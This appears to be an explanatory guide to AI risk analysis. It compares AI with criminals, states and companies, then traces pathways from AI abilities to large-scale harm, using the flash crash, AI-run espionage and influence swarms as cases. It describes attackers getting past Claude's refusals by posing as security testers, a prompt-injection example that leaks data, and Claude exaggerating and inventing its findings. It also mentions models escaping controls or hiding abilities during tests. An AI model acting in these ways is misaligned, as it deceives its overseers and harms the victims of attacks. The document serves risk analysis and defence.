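The entries in this table are judgements about typical cases in late 2026, not measurements. The last column describes a general model working as an agent.

| | Criminals | States | Companies | Trading algorithms | AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Hours to months | Usually weeks to years | Days to months for a big decision | Fractions of a second | Seconds for a step, hours for a long job |
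| Cost per action | Wages or a share of the takings | High, but taxes pay for it | Wages | Almost nothing once built | Cents to dollars |
| Copying | Slow: recruit and train | Slow: recruit and train | Slow: hire and train | Instant, for one narrow job | Instant, within limits on computing power and access |
| Need for human cooperation | Accomplices, money launderers | Thousands of officials, police and soldiers | Staff, suppliers, customers | A few developers and traders | A few operators, plus whoever supplies the model and hardware |
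| Response to punishment | Fear of being caught deters some | Sanctions and retaliation deter some | Fines matter, and managers fear prison | None, but their owners respond | None to rely on, but their owners respond |
| Attribution | Often slow | Often deniable | Usually easy | Exchanges keep records, but analysis takes months | Hard, because different users' attacks can look alike |
| Liability | Personal | Limited by state immunity | The company, sometimes its managers | The firm that runs them | The user, perhaps the developer; partly untested |
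| Tendency to fail alike | Low | Low | Moderate, through shared suppliers | High if strategies are similar | High if they share a model |

AI is unusual in that it can be copied quickly and cheaply and can also do a wide range of tasks that until now needed people. No single row in the table sets it apart from all the other columns. For example, trading algorithms are faster, and states can be just as hard to identify or sue.

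### Speed and the flash crash

Attackers with AI agents can steal data within minutes of breaking in. Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026) quotes the security researcher Florian Roth, who points out that an alert may arrive in seconds, but deciding to shut down an important system can still take an hour.

The objection is that machines have outpaced people before, and regulators coped. The best precedent is the flash crash of 6 May 2010. US share prices were already falling because of worries about Greek debt when, at 2:32 pm, an investment firm started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. According to the joint report by the two US market regulators, the program was set to sell at 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, whatever the price.

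High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought many of these contracts and then passed them back and forth among themselves. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but ended up holding only about 200 more. This raised the trading volume, so the selling program sold faster. At 2:45:28, a safeguard at the futures exchange stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Buyers came back and the price began to recover, although some individual shares later traded at a penny and others at $100,000. By about 3 pm, most prices were realistic again.

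*From Slaves to Synths?* (Chesterman, 2026), a draft book chapter on whether AI could be a legal person, describes a trading algorithm wiping a trillion dollars from markets in minutes. The sum is about right, but most of the value returned the same afternoon, and no single algorithm caused the loss. According to regulators, the crash came from the way trading programs reacted to one another, so it is mainly an example of an outcome that nobody chose.

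In the 2010 crash, the Dow Jones index fell by about 9%, short of the 10% fall needed to halt the whole market. From that June, exchanges also paused trading in a large company's shares for five minutes if the price moved by 10% within five minutes. Since 2013, a fall of 7% in the S&P 500 has halted the whole market for 15 minutes, a fall of 13% halts it again, and a fall of 20% closes it for the day. Market-wide halts occurred four times in March 2020. "AI as Normal Technology", an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, cites the curbs that followed the crash as a model for regulating new and risky uses of AI.

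Circuit breakers work because an exchange can stop all traders at once, a short pause does little harm, and the exchange can cancel absurd trades afterwards. A bank that delays large transfers to new accounts has some of the same advantages. A hospital under cyberattack has almost none of them, because it can't safely shut down for 15 minutes and nobody can undo the theft of patient records. Before treating the flash crash as a reassuring precedent, an analyst should check who could halt activity, how much harm a pause would do, and whether anyone could undo the damage.

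### What a million conversations cost

The persuasion experiments found that AI's advantage over expert debaters within a conversation came from throughput. The cost of labour gives it a further advantage across many conversations. One million conversations of 14 minutes each take

1,000,000 × 14 / 60 ≈ 233,000 hours

or about 117 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. To estimate what a model would cost, assume that:

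- The model sends six replies of 300 words in each conversation. Developers charge by the *token*, a fragment of a word, and 300 words are about 400 tokens, so it writes 2,400 tokens.
- Before each reply, the model processes 1,000 tokens of instructions and the conversation so far. If the person's messages average 50 tokens, that adds up to about 13,000 tokens.
- The developer charges $5 per million tokens processed and $25 per million written, roughly the price of a strong model in early 2026.

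Each conversation then costs 13,000 × $5 / 1,000,000 for processing and 2,400 × $25 / 1,000,000 for writing, or about 12.5 cents. A million of them cost $125,000.

Workers paid $15 an hour would cost $3.5 million, 28 times as much as the AI. But a scam operation that pays $2 an hour would spend only $467,000. Many models also write hidden reasoning before they answer, and developers charge for that too. If this adds 1,000 tokens per reply, the AI's bill rises to $275,000, and the low-paid workers cost less than twice as much. Analysts who compare AI with an office worker in London will overestimate how much AI saves a criminal who already exploits cheap labour.

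Some criminals don't pay for the AI they use. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes an attacker who used an access key stolen from a victim to run further attacks for about three weeks, presumably at the victim's expense.

The difference in timing is greater than the difference in price. Holding a million conversations in one eight-hour day would take about 29,000 people. No gang could hire and train that many people for one day and keep the plan secret. An operator with AI needs enough computing power for 29,000 simultaneous conversations, which is a lot, but doesn't need to recruit anyone. The estimate leaves out the cost of fake accounts and of getting a million people to reply, which may well be the larger expenses.

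### How much human labour attacks still need

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) is the most detailed public account of AI doing an attacker's work. In September 2025, the company detected a group using its programming agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations. It identified the group as Chinese and state-sponsored. The targets included technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

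It estimates that AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the main decisions, such as when to begin an attack and which data to take. In one example, the AI worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes. If four hours of AI work needed ten minutes of supervision, one person could oversee 24 such jobs at once.

The real number was probably lower, because Claude often exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, for example, so the operators had to check its results. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figures, which come from its own records. The company also sells Claude for cyber defence, so it benefits when people believe that security teams need AI. Still, it had little to gain from revealing that spies had used its product successfully.

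By autumn 2026, attackers no longer had to build such a system themselves, because they could download agentic offensive frameworks, which let language models carry out several stages of an attack. CISA's *Defending Against Malicious Use of Agentic Offensive Frameworks* (2026), a bulletin from the US cybersecurity agency, confirms "numerous incidents" at federal agencies, state and local governments and operators of critical infrastructure. In *CISA responding to ‘numerous’ AI attacks on federal, state agencies*, Greig (2026) reports that CISA wouldn't say how many federal agencies were affected, and that Canadian officials dealt with cases in which attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access to its cloud systems in less than three hours.

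Other governments have confirmed attacks. The British prime minister said that an AI attack had breached the Department for Work and Pensions, according to TechRadar's *'We are too busy currently'*. The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026) reports that, of the first five AI-agent attacks confirmed in Switzerland, four succeeded. This may overstate how often such attacks succeed, because authorities are more likely to hear about an attack that worked.

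CISA states that the frameworks let attackers work faster and reach more organisations, but do not change their techniques or the weaknesses they target. An FBI alert quoted in ETV Bharat's *Google Finds Hackers Using AI Agents To Launch Attacks* (2026) adds that one framework, ARTEX, lets people with minimal technical expertise run complex attacks on several targets at once.

Cheap labour also changes who is worth attacking. Roth argues that skilled attackers used to be scarce, so they concentrated on valuable targets, while everyone else faced only crude automated scans. An attack is profitable on average if the prize exceeds the attack's cost divided by its chance of success. To use invented figures, if an attack takes $2,000 of skilled labour and succeeds 5% of the time, the prize must exceed $40,000. If AI cuts the cost to $50 and the success rate stays the same, the threshold falls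 to $1,000, which would make even a village dentist worth attacking.

Human labour still limits criminals, though. The Business Times' *Overwhelmed cyber firms turn away hack victims as AI-powered attacks surge* (2026), a Reuters survey of 16 firms, describes a gang that told a victim trying to pay its ransom, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." Many of the firms reported 30% to 100% more breaches in October than a year earlier or than in the rest of 2026, but two reported no increase over the previous October. At another, Rapid7, the total rose by 41% while the number of severe incidents stayed level. Rapid7's figures are consistent with AI mostly adding smaller attacks, but data from one firm can't establish this.

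### Whether companies and states are already superhuman

Companies and states already do things that no individual could, such as designing an airliner or running a tax system, and some people are relaxed about superhuman AI for this reason. Arbital's *Corporations vs. superintelligences* replies that companies are superhuman mainly at work they can divide among many people, such as aircraft design. A company the size of Microsoft that wanted to win at Go in 2010 could have done little better than pick the best player among its employees. In 1999, Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of people who voted on their moves over the internet.

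Suppose a company needs a strategy. The work can't be split into parts, so the company asks many people for ideas and uses the best one. If the quality of a single idea averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, the best of 10 ideas will average about 131, the best of 100 about 150 and the best of 1,000 about 165. The last 900 people add only 15 points. These figures are optimistic because they assume that people think independently and that the boss recognises the best idea.

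Running more copies of an AI system, like hiring more people, increases the amount of work done more than its quality. A thousand copies of a mediocre strategist can get through a thousand times as much paperwork, but their strategies will be only somewhat better than one copy's, particularly if they all have similar ideas. However, one copy of a chess engine can outplay every human, which no company could achieve by hiring people. The comparison between AI and organisations therefore depends on whether the task can be divided. If it can, large organisations have probably done it at a superhuman level for years, and AI mainly makes it cheaper and opens it to smaller groups. If it can't, a superhuman system may provide a capability that no organisation had before.

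According to Arbital, companies also think no faster than the people in them, and they operate among rivals, governments and a public of similar intelligence. But Arbital's comparison is with a hypothetical AI that could improve its own reasoning and outwit everyone. The AI systems of 2026 excel in some domains and blunder in others. They share the hypothetical AI's advantages of speed and copying but, like companies, operate among rivals and governments.

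Comparing AI with companies and states is also a little artificial when they use AI themselves. A company with AI keeps its money, lawyers and political contacts, and no longer has to wait for thousands of employees to do the work. For most risk analyses, an organization using AI is a more realistic comparison than either a company or an AI system alone.

### People who can refuse

Companies and states depend on people, and people can refuse orders or report them. When hardliners tried to seize power in Moscow in August 1991, members of the elite Alpha unit refused to storm the Russian parliament building, and the coup collapsed within three days. Arbital argues that even tobacco companies consist of people who would object to some things.

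The size of a project affects how well this check works. If each of *n* people independently has a probability *q* of refusing or reporting the plan, the chance that nobody does is

(1 − *q*)ⁿ

If each person has a 1% chance of objecting (*q* = 1%), a project that needs 117 people has a 31% chance of proceeding without an objection. If AI does most of the work and the project needs only three people, the chance is 97%. Real people don't decide independently, since employers choose loyal staff and one refusal encourages others. But AI labour can clearly still weaken this check by reducing the number of people who might object, even if no individual becomes less honest.

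A state might benefit most from this in surveillance. The Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff in 1989, not counting informants. Language models can now read letters and compile files quickly, and Anthropic's 2026 report mentions surveillance systems built to identify and monitor dissidents. AI can't yet replace soldiers and police in the street, so a government still needs their support.

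AI models can refuse too, because developers train them to. But all copies of a model share the same training, so a story that deceives one copy will often deceive the rest. The group in the espionage campaign got round Claude's training by claiming to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences. A dishonest employer, by contrast, might have to deceive 117 workers, some of whom would talk to each other.

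In the main reply, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor describe AI as a tool that people and organisations can and should continue to control. On this view, an AI system always depends on human cooperation, because somebody owns it, runs the hardware and answers to the law. The espionage case partly supports them, as Anthropic noticed the misuse, banned the accounts and warned the victims.

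That reply works best when the attacker rents someone else's model. It is weaker when the attacker runs a downloaded model on their own computers, because no provider is watching. It fails if the people with bad intentions run the AI company or the government that controls it. The check still exists in that case, but it depends on a few engineers and officials instead of a whole workforce. An analyst should record who they are and whether the law protects them if they speak up.

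### AI-run influence accounts

Reliance on human labour limited one state's influence operation, and AI might remove that limit. *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2025) describes the Twitter campaign by Russia's Internet Research Agency around the 2016 US election. One per cent of users saw 70% of its content, and research found no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. Schroeder and colleagues don't call the campaign a complete failure, since the agency also aimed to spread distrust, but they argue that paying people to run the accounts limited how much it could post and how quickly it could try new approaches.

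Those people could also describe their work to journalists, as Lyudmila Savchuk did after taking a job at the agency in early 2015. The 2016 campaign still went ahead, so exposing an operation doesn't necessarily stop it.

Schroeder and colleagues define a *malicious AI swarm* as a set of AI-controlled accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a shared goal in varied words, adapt to people's reactions, need little supervision and can work across several platforms. One operator could run thousands of these accounts. For example, in a town debating a new bypass, forty accounts could pose as residents with different jobs, tempers and spelling mistakes, then gradually adopt the same view. A reader might mistake the operator's one opinion for forty independent ones.

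Variety also makes the accounts harder to detect. Platforms often find fake accounts by looking for groups that behave too much alike, and AI can give each account its own style and schedule. Schroeder and colleagues still recommend monitoring for unusual coordination, because attackers would at least have to spend more to hide it.

The paper acknowledges that most of the harms it describes are predictions. It says the pathways to them depend on how platforms work, and that people may move to smaller groups or rely more on trusted news outlets. It does report signs that one newer tactic is already in use. The pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network publishes duplicate articles across hundreds of websites that few people visit, apparently so that AI developers' crawlers will collect them for training. This is evidence that the network is trying to influence AI systems, but it doesn't show that the attempt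 has worked.

### Punishment, attribution and liability

A prison sentence can deter a burglar, but switching off one copy of a model doesn't deter the next copy. This matters less when someone uses AI as a tool, because the law can punish the user. The law can't imprison a company either, so it deters companies partly through their managers, who worry about their own liability. Deterrence is much harder when an AI agent acts outside its instructions, because the agent has no reason to fear a fine, though a fine might make its developer more careful next time.

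Investigators have to identify a user before anyone can punish them. Investigators used to treat a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state or a well-funded gang. Anthropic's 2026 report says this sign is no longer reliable, because a lone activist and a state espionage operator had each run campaigns that would recently have required many skilled people. Another Anthropic study, of 832 accounts banned for malicious cyber activity, also questions whether technical sophistication shows how much risk an attacker poses. If a government mistakes a teenager for a foreign intelligence service, it could retaliate against a country that did nothing.

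On the other hand, AI attacks currently leave plenty of evidence. Google's researchers found that attackers give up stealth for speed and that their tools leave traces in network traffic and code, though the researchers expect this to change. Companies that host models also keep records, which let Anthropic reconstruct the espionage campaign in detail.

Even good records take time to interpret. US regulators took almost five months to publish their full account of the flash crash. In 2015, prosecutors charged Navinder Sarao, a London trader, over large orders that he had never intended to complete, and claimed that these had contributed to the crash. Experts still disagree about how much the orders contributed.

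On liability, Chesterman argues against making AI systems legal persons like companies. A company's decisions trace back to people, and it usually has assets. If a self-driving car were a legal person, its manufacturer could argue that the car should pay the damages, but the car would own nothing. Existing law generally treats a program's error as the user's own. Chesterman would rather strengthen these rules, with traceable code, strict duties of oversight and money set aside for possible harm.

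This is convincing for AI as a tool, but harder to apply when an agent acts outside its instructions, because the developer, the user and whoever granted access may blame one another. California's attorney general has sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face incident, alleging inadequate safeguards and misleading statements about safety. OpenAI rejects the allegations. A ruling could help clarify what developers owe to outsiders. Liability is weakest for an outcome that nobody chose, such as the imagined bank run, in which a million customers each legally moved their own money.

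### Failing alike

Copies of an AI model can all make the same mistake at once, whereas people in a large organisation make different mistakes on different days. Suppose that 1,000 clinics use AI to check prescriptions, and each clinic's system has a 1% chance of a serious failure on any given day. If the systems are independent, about ten clinics have a problem each day, and neighbouring clinics can help. If the systems share a model and a flaw in it affects them all, the average is still ten failures a day, but all 1,000 fail together on about one day in 100 and none fail on the other days. Risk estimates based on averages would be the same in both cases.

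Ordinary software faults can also cause shared failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. But a shared system can also be easier to repair, because one correction may reach every user. An analyst should therefore find out how many apparently separate services in a sector run on the same model, and whether they could keep working without it for a day.

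Attackers' AI tools can also share the same weaknesses. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre, quoted by Help Net Security, expects current attack frameworks to get caught by honeypots, decoy systems that exist only to reveal intruders. A cautious human attacker might suspect a trap when access is too easy, but for now many copies of the same hurried agent are likely to miss it.

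## How to trace the paths from one ability to large-scale harm

Even an ability that no one has had before does no harm by itself. The fifth step of the analysis is to write out the *risk pathway*, the chain of events that leads from a hazard to a harm, and look for missing links.

### Building a pathway in both directions

Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI*, borrow a method that engineers use to estimate the chance of accidents in nuclear power stations and spacecraft. They divide a pathway into six parts. One of their examples is an AI system that answers questions using a store of documents:

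1. *Source:* the system can add outside documents to its store.
2. *First hazard:* an attacker could plant a document containing false data or hidden instructions.
3. *Intermediate step:* the system processes the document and files it with the others.
4. *Propagation*, or how the problem spreads: the system retrieves the document during a routine query and follows the instructions.
5. *Final hazard:* it forwards sensitive data to an outsider.
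6. *Harm:* people lose their privacy.

An analyst can trace a path forward from the ability, asking at each step what could happen next, or backward from the harm, asking what would have to be true for it to occur. Each direction finds paths that the other misses. Suppose the harm is that a city's residents stop drinking tap water. An analyst who starts from AI's skill at hacking will think of the treatment plant's computers, while one who starts from the harm may notice that a convincing false warning that the water is poisoned could be enough.

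At each link, the analyst should ask whether the step also requires access, money, materials, physical action or other people's consent. If one of these requirements is missing and nothing can replace it, the chain stops there, however impressive the ability.

Substitutes are easy to overlook. Say a thief needs the code to a door. He has a 10% chance of buying it from an employee, a 5% chance of guessing it and a 2% chance of finding it written down. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one method works is

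1 − (0.9 × 0.95 × 0.98) ≈ 16%

Making sure that no employee sells the code reduces this to about 7%, so the chain is weaker but still intact.

### Misuse, accident and gradual change

The table shows three invented pathways. In the first, a small group wants to make a dangerous pathogen. In the second, an agent that manages energy use switches off the refrigeration in vaccine warehouses. In the third, a government lets AI decide disability claims until no people are left who can do it themselves.

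| | Deliberate misuse | Accident | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ability | Solving laboratory problems better than experts | Cutting energy bills better than engineers | Deciding claims faster and more consistently than staff |
| Access | A model that will answer | Permission to change the refrigeration settings | A contract with the benefits agency |
| Money | Equipment and premises | Almost none | A budget that rewards cutting staff |
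| Materials | Biological materials that suppliers may refuse to sell | None | Claimants' records |
| Physical action | Long, skilled work by hand | None, because the controls are online | None |
| Human consent | Accomplices agree, and nobody reports them | A manager approved the permissions, perhaps months ago | Ministers, managers and unions accept each cut |
| What could stop it | A supplier refuses the order | A separate temperature alarm | Staff keep deciding some claims themselves |

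In the misuse case, AI supplies advice and the group has to find everything else. If the group can't get the materials, even perfect advice is useless. The analyst should still check whether AI makes the other requirements easier to meet, for example by reducing the number of accomplices needed, since any of them might go to the police.

Wisakanto and colleagues distinguish between hazards that come from competence and hazards that come from incompetence. The warehouse accident combines both, because the agent is very good at saving electricity but doesn't take into account what the refrigerators are for. The loss would be local at one warehouse, and national only if the same agent ran most of the warehouses, including those that hold the spare stock. No person has to do anything after the permissions are in place, so the whole chain could run overnight. But a cheap thermometer with an alarm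 that the agent can't switch off would stop the chain.

The benefits pathway might take ten years, and every step might look like an improvement. People would have many chances to object, but no obvious time to do it.

### Sudden and accumulating catastrophe

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) makes a similar distinction for the worst outcomes, human extinction or a permanent loss of humanity's potential to thrive. A *decisive* catastrophe has an abrupt, enormous cause, such as a superintelligent system seizing the resources that people need. In an *accumulative* catastrophe, smaller harms such as misinformation, unfair automated decisions and economic instability build up over a long period. They weaken society until a shock it would once have survived causes an irreversible collapse.

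Both kinds can end suddenly, so the speed of the final event doesn't distinguish them. A rusty bridge may fall in seconds under a lorry that has crossed it every day for years.

Recovery times are better evidence of accumulating harms, which should make society take longer to recover from shocks of similar size. For example, hospitals might need two days to return to normal after a computer failure this year, but a week after a similar failure in five years. A decisive catastrophe could happen without any such decline. Its warning signs would be in the AI systems themselves, such as a model escaping its controls or hiding its abilities during tests. After a disaster, investigators could ask whether another ordinary shock would soon have had the same effect. If so, the accumulated weakness was probably the main cause.

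Steady or improving recovery times would be evidence against the accumulative account, but little evidence either way about the decisive one. But Kasirzadeh leaves locating the critical thresholds to other work, so a supporter of the accumulative account can always reply that society hasn't reached one yet. An analyst should therefore choose the indicators, and the level that would cause concern, before looking at the data.

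Kasirzadeh compares the accumulation of AI harms to the build-up of greenhouse gases and nuclear weapons. The nuclear example shows that people can reverse a build-up, since the world's stockpile has fallen by more than four fifths since the mid-1980s. Gradual and sudden catastrophes can also combine, because a society weakened by ordinary harms may be less able to stop a sudden catastrophe.

### Dependence and loss of skill

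Dependence is a common form of accumulation. People let AI do a task and stop practising it, so their skill declines. They then find it harder to notice when the system is wrong, and if it fails or its owner doubles the price, they can't do the work themselves. Losing a skill matters when people still need it to check the system or replace it. Hardly anyone can start a car with a hand crank now, but this does little harm because modern cars don't need one.

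The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to look for growths in the bowel, including adenomas, which can become cancerous. AI tools can highlight suspicious spots during the examination. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) examined how doctors who regularly used such a tool performed without it. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, the study covered 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. They found at least one adenoma in 226 of 795 procedures (28.4%) in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 145 of the 648 procedures they did without AI (22.4%) in the three months afterwards.

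The fall was 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, so the true change could be slight or very serious. The study was observational and compared two periods without randomly assigning doctors to use AI, so the season, the mix of patients or some other trend might explain part of the difference. HMP Global Learning Network reports that patients aged 60 or over had 3.6 times the odds of a detected adenoma, which shows how much the mix of patients can matter. After the researchers adjusted for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower following exposure to AI, but they could not adjust for differences that nobody recorded.

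Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost skill. Three months is a short time for an experienced doctor to forget how to recognise a growth. They may instead have become less attentive when working without the tool, an effect that might wear off within weeks. Testing them again after a month without AI would help separate the two explanations. Budzyń and colleagues conclude only that continuous exposure to AI "might" reduce detection. *Augmentation or erosion?* found no other study with direct evidence of clinicians losing skill in this way. An editorial titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling* discusses a study by Okumura and colleagues that suggests the opposite.

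The comparison also leaves out the procedures done with AI, so it can't show whether patients were worse off overall. Suppose that AI raises detection from 28% to 34%, while detection without it falls to 22%. If AI is available for a share *u* of procedures, the average detection rate is

34*u* + 22(1 − *u*)

which is above 28 whenever *u* is more than a half. If AI raises detection only to 29%, it has to be available for at least 86% of procedures to make up for the loss. The smaller benefit is worth considering because, as *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* points out, recent studies of everyday practice have questioned the gains seen in randomised trials.

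On these averages, a hospital with reliable computers might reasonably accept some dependence on them, but hospitals that share a system would all fall to 22% at once if it failed. A subtle fault could be worse than a breakdown, because a system that misses one kind of growth without warning does more harm when doctors have stopped looking for growths themselves.

Replacing the system becomes much harder once the experienced staff have retired. They could have refreshed a rusty skill, but newcomers who have always worked with AI may never have learned it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment* that the expectation of automation alone can discourage people from learning a skill. If students think that AI will be reading X-rays by the time they qualify, fewer will train as radiologists, and hospitals will have more reason to buy the AI.

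An analyst can measure dependence by asking staff to work without AI for a planned session and comparing the results with earlier ones. Managers can test whether staff can still check the system by inserting known errors and counting how many they catch. Airport security similarly adds fake images of weapons to luggage X-rays. The analyst should also record how long it would take to train replacements.

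### The argument for gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues extend the idea of dependence to society as a whole. They argue that people could permanently lose control of their future, even if no AI system tried to take it, because economies, cultures and governments would no longer need them. The argument has six premises, and most of them are open to objection.

1. *Economies, cultures and states broadly serve people, but nothing guarantees that they will.* Few would dispute this, given how often governments have seized property and taken away rights.
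2. *Two things keep them serving people: deliberate acts, such as voting and choosing what to buy, and their need for human work.* Pay for labour has accounted for about 60% of the US economy for over a century, and a government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers can't treat them too badly. However, deliberate acts may matter more than the paper suggests. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote.
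3. *If AI does the work, people lose influence.* The paper's best evidence is that states which live on oil revenue tend to be less accountable to their citizens. Norway is a counterexample, perhaps because it was a democracy before it found oil. But it is only a partial one, since Norwegians still do the work and pay taxes.
4. *Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.* A video app that profits from compulsive viewing could become much better at causing it. AI could also help users and regulators to resist, so the outcome depends partly on who has the better systems.
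5. *Trouble in one system spreads to the others.* Tobacco companies, for example, used their wealth to influence both governments and public attitudes. But influence can also protect people, as when governments break up monopolies. The premise shows that harm *can* spread, which is weaker than showing that it will.
6. *If all the systems drift together, people end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.* Losing influence in a rich economy is very different from starving in one. To get from the first to the second, AI-run businesses would have to outbid people for land and energy, and governments would have to let them. Kulveit and colleagues reply that even a comfortable version would be an enormous loss, because humanity could no longer choose its own direction.

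The state could stop the chain by supporting people whose jobs disappear. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) models a pathway in which AI displaces workers until they can't afford basic necessities, and concludes that much of the work of reducing the risk would have to be managing AI's integration into society and meeting people's needs. Kulveit and colleagues accept that state support could solve the economic problem, but think it would leave people relying on the state for their income when the state no longer relied on their taxes.

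Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects more broadly to the scenarios of Kasirzadeh and of Kulveit and colleagues. He argues that in these scenarios feedback only makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe without serious opposition, whereas real people interpret what is happening to them, form movements and fight back. He expects that the anticipation of very advanced AI could cause major upheaval even before the technology arrives.

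The criticism is partly unfair to Kulveit and colleagues, who do ask why people wouldn't notice and resist. They answer that any company or country that holds back loses out to competitors, and that AI could help governments predict and suppress protests. These reasons suggest that resistance might fail, but they don't show that it would. An analyst should treat "people accept this change" as a link with its own probability at every stage. Resistance could also do damage, so a broken link doesn't necessarily mean a good outcome.

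The argument is hard to test early. In a simplified model that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise at first and collapse only shortly before full automation, so rising wages wouldn't refute the argument. The researchers propose more direct indicators, including the share of major company decisions made mainly by AI and how effectively democratic processes still influence outcomes.

### When narrow systems combine

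AI that could replace people across the whole economy need not be a single general system. Eric Drexler argued in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) that many AI services, each built for a limited task, could together provide the abilities that people expect from a general superintelligence. Some of these services would develop new ones.

Narrow systems can also combine on a much smaller scale. Suppose three teams each assess one product for its potential use in fraud. One product identifies who wrote anonymous posts, another writes persuasive messages, and the third imitates voices on the telephone. The first team sees little danger because its product can't contact anybody. The second notes that its product can't identify targets or find out what worries them, and the third that its product can't compose a convincing script. Each team describes its own product correctly, but another product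 supplies what each one lacks, so a fraudster can complete the chain by passing the results from one to the next.

Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical, because twelve abilities form 66 pairs and 220 groups of three. Wisakanto and colleagues examine pairs systematically and, for larger groups, recommend working from lists of known and imagined threats. A quicker method is to go back to each link marked "missing" and ask whether any other available system could supply it. Twelve pathways with three missing links each would produce 36 questions. The analyst should ask them again when new products appear, including products from unrelated fields.

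### When every link is possible but the whole is unlikely

Looking for combinations can lead to the opposite mistake. Imagine that an AI-written rumour starts a run on a bank, the panic spreads abroad, a government falls, its successor blames a neighbour, and after several more steps there is a war. Each event could plausibly follow from the one before. But if the story has ten links and each has a 70% chance, the probability of the whole is

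0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.028

or about 3%. Extra detail tends to make a story more convincing, even though every added condition makes it less likely.

The calculation is correct only if each 70% is the chance of that link *given that all the earlier ones have happened*. Wisakanto and colleagues build this into their method by multiplying, for example, the chance that an ability exists, the chance that someone misuses it if it exists, and the chance of harm if they do. Ignoring this can make the answer far too low. Suppose that half of all criminal groups are well organised and complete each link 95% of the time, while the other half manage only 45%. The average at the first link is still 70%, but the share of groups that complete all ten is

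0.5 × 0.95¹⁰ + 0.5 × 0.45¹⁰ ≈ 0.30

or 30%, ten times the earlier answer. The disorganised groups drop out early, so those that reach the later links are mostly the competent ones.

Someone who wants a reassuring answer can also get one by dividing the same story into twenty links with a 70% chance each, which brings the total below 0.1%. A link should have its own probability only if it could fail after the previous one had succeeded. The 3% is also the chance for only one route. Other routes may lead to the same harm, and many people may attempt each of them. With 50 independent attempts at 3% each, the chance that at least one succeeds is 78%.

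Wisakanto and colleagues guard against underestimation by having teams discuss their disagreements and then adopt the highest estimate that remains. This is a sensible way to choose which pathways to investigate, but it produces cautious figures rather than best guesses. Anyone who compares these figures with an ordinary forecast, or adds them up across pathways, will overstate the risk.

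## How to estimate the risk that AI adds

The sixth step of the analysis is to estimate how much harm to expect and how much of it would happen even without AI, since a pathway shows only how a harm could come about.

*Baseline risk* is the harm to expect if the AI system were not available, and *marginal risk* is the risk with the system minus that baseline. Suppose thieves steal 100 bicycles a year in a town, and 130 a year after a shop starts selling a better bolt cutter. If nothing else changed, the baseline is 100 and the marginal risk is 30. *Uplift* is how much more an actor can do with AI than without it. In the example, it is whatever the new bolt cutter lets a thief do that the old one didn't, such as cutting a thicker lock.

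The analyst has to decide what "not available" means. Someone who wants to know how AI as a whole affects fraud should imagine a world without AI. A company deciding whether to release another model should imagine a world that already has its competitors' models. Suppose fraud would cost $50 million a year without AI, costs $200 million with the models already on sale, and would cost $220 million after the release. The new model adds $20 million, while AI as a whole adds $170 million. Both figures are correct, but the company will prefer the first. If ten developers each release a model that adds $20 million, each can truthfully call its own contribution small, even though together they add $200 million. An analyst should therefore report both figures.

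### The formula

For deliberate misuse, the usual formula is

expected yearly harm = actors × attempts per actor × probability of success × damage per success

Here are some invented figures for one kind of fraud:

| | Without AI | With AI | Multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actors | 100 | 150 | 1.5 |
| Attempts per actor each year | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| Probability of success | 5% | 8% | 1.6 |
| Damage per success | $1 million | $1.2 million | 1.2 |
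| Expected yearly harm | $50 million | $288 million | 5.76 |

The marginal risk is $238 million a year. No factor more than doubled, but the harm is almost six times as large because the increases multiply. An analyst who tested only whether AI makes each attempt more likely to succeed would have expected the harm to rise by 60%.

Now suppose that banks introduce a check that brings the success rate back to 5%, its level without AI. The harm falls to 150 × 20 × 0.05 × $1.2 million, or $180 million. This is still 3.6 times the baseline, because more fraudsters are trying more often and taking more when they succeed.

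The formula also works for accidents if the analyst counts deployed systems instead of actors, and risky decisions instead of attempts. If 2,000 warehouses each use an agent that adjusts the refrigeration once a day, and one adjustment in a million spoils stock worth $3 million, the expected harm is 2,000 × 365 × 0.000001 × $3 million, or about $2.2 million a year. Gradual changes, such as a profession losing its skills, have no natural unit to count, so measuring them repeatedly is more useful than applying the formula.

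### What the formula leaves out

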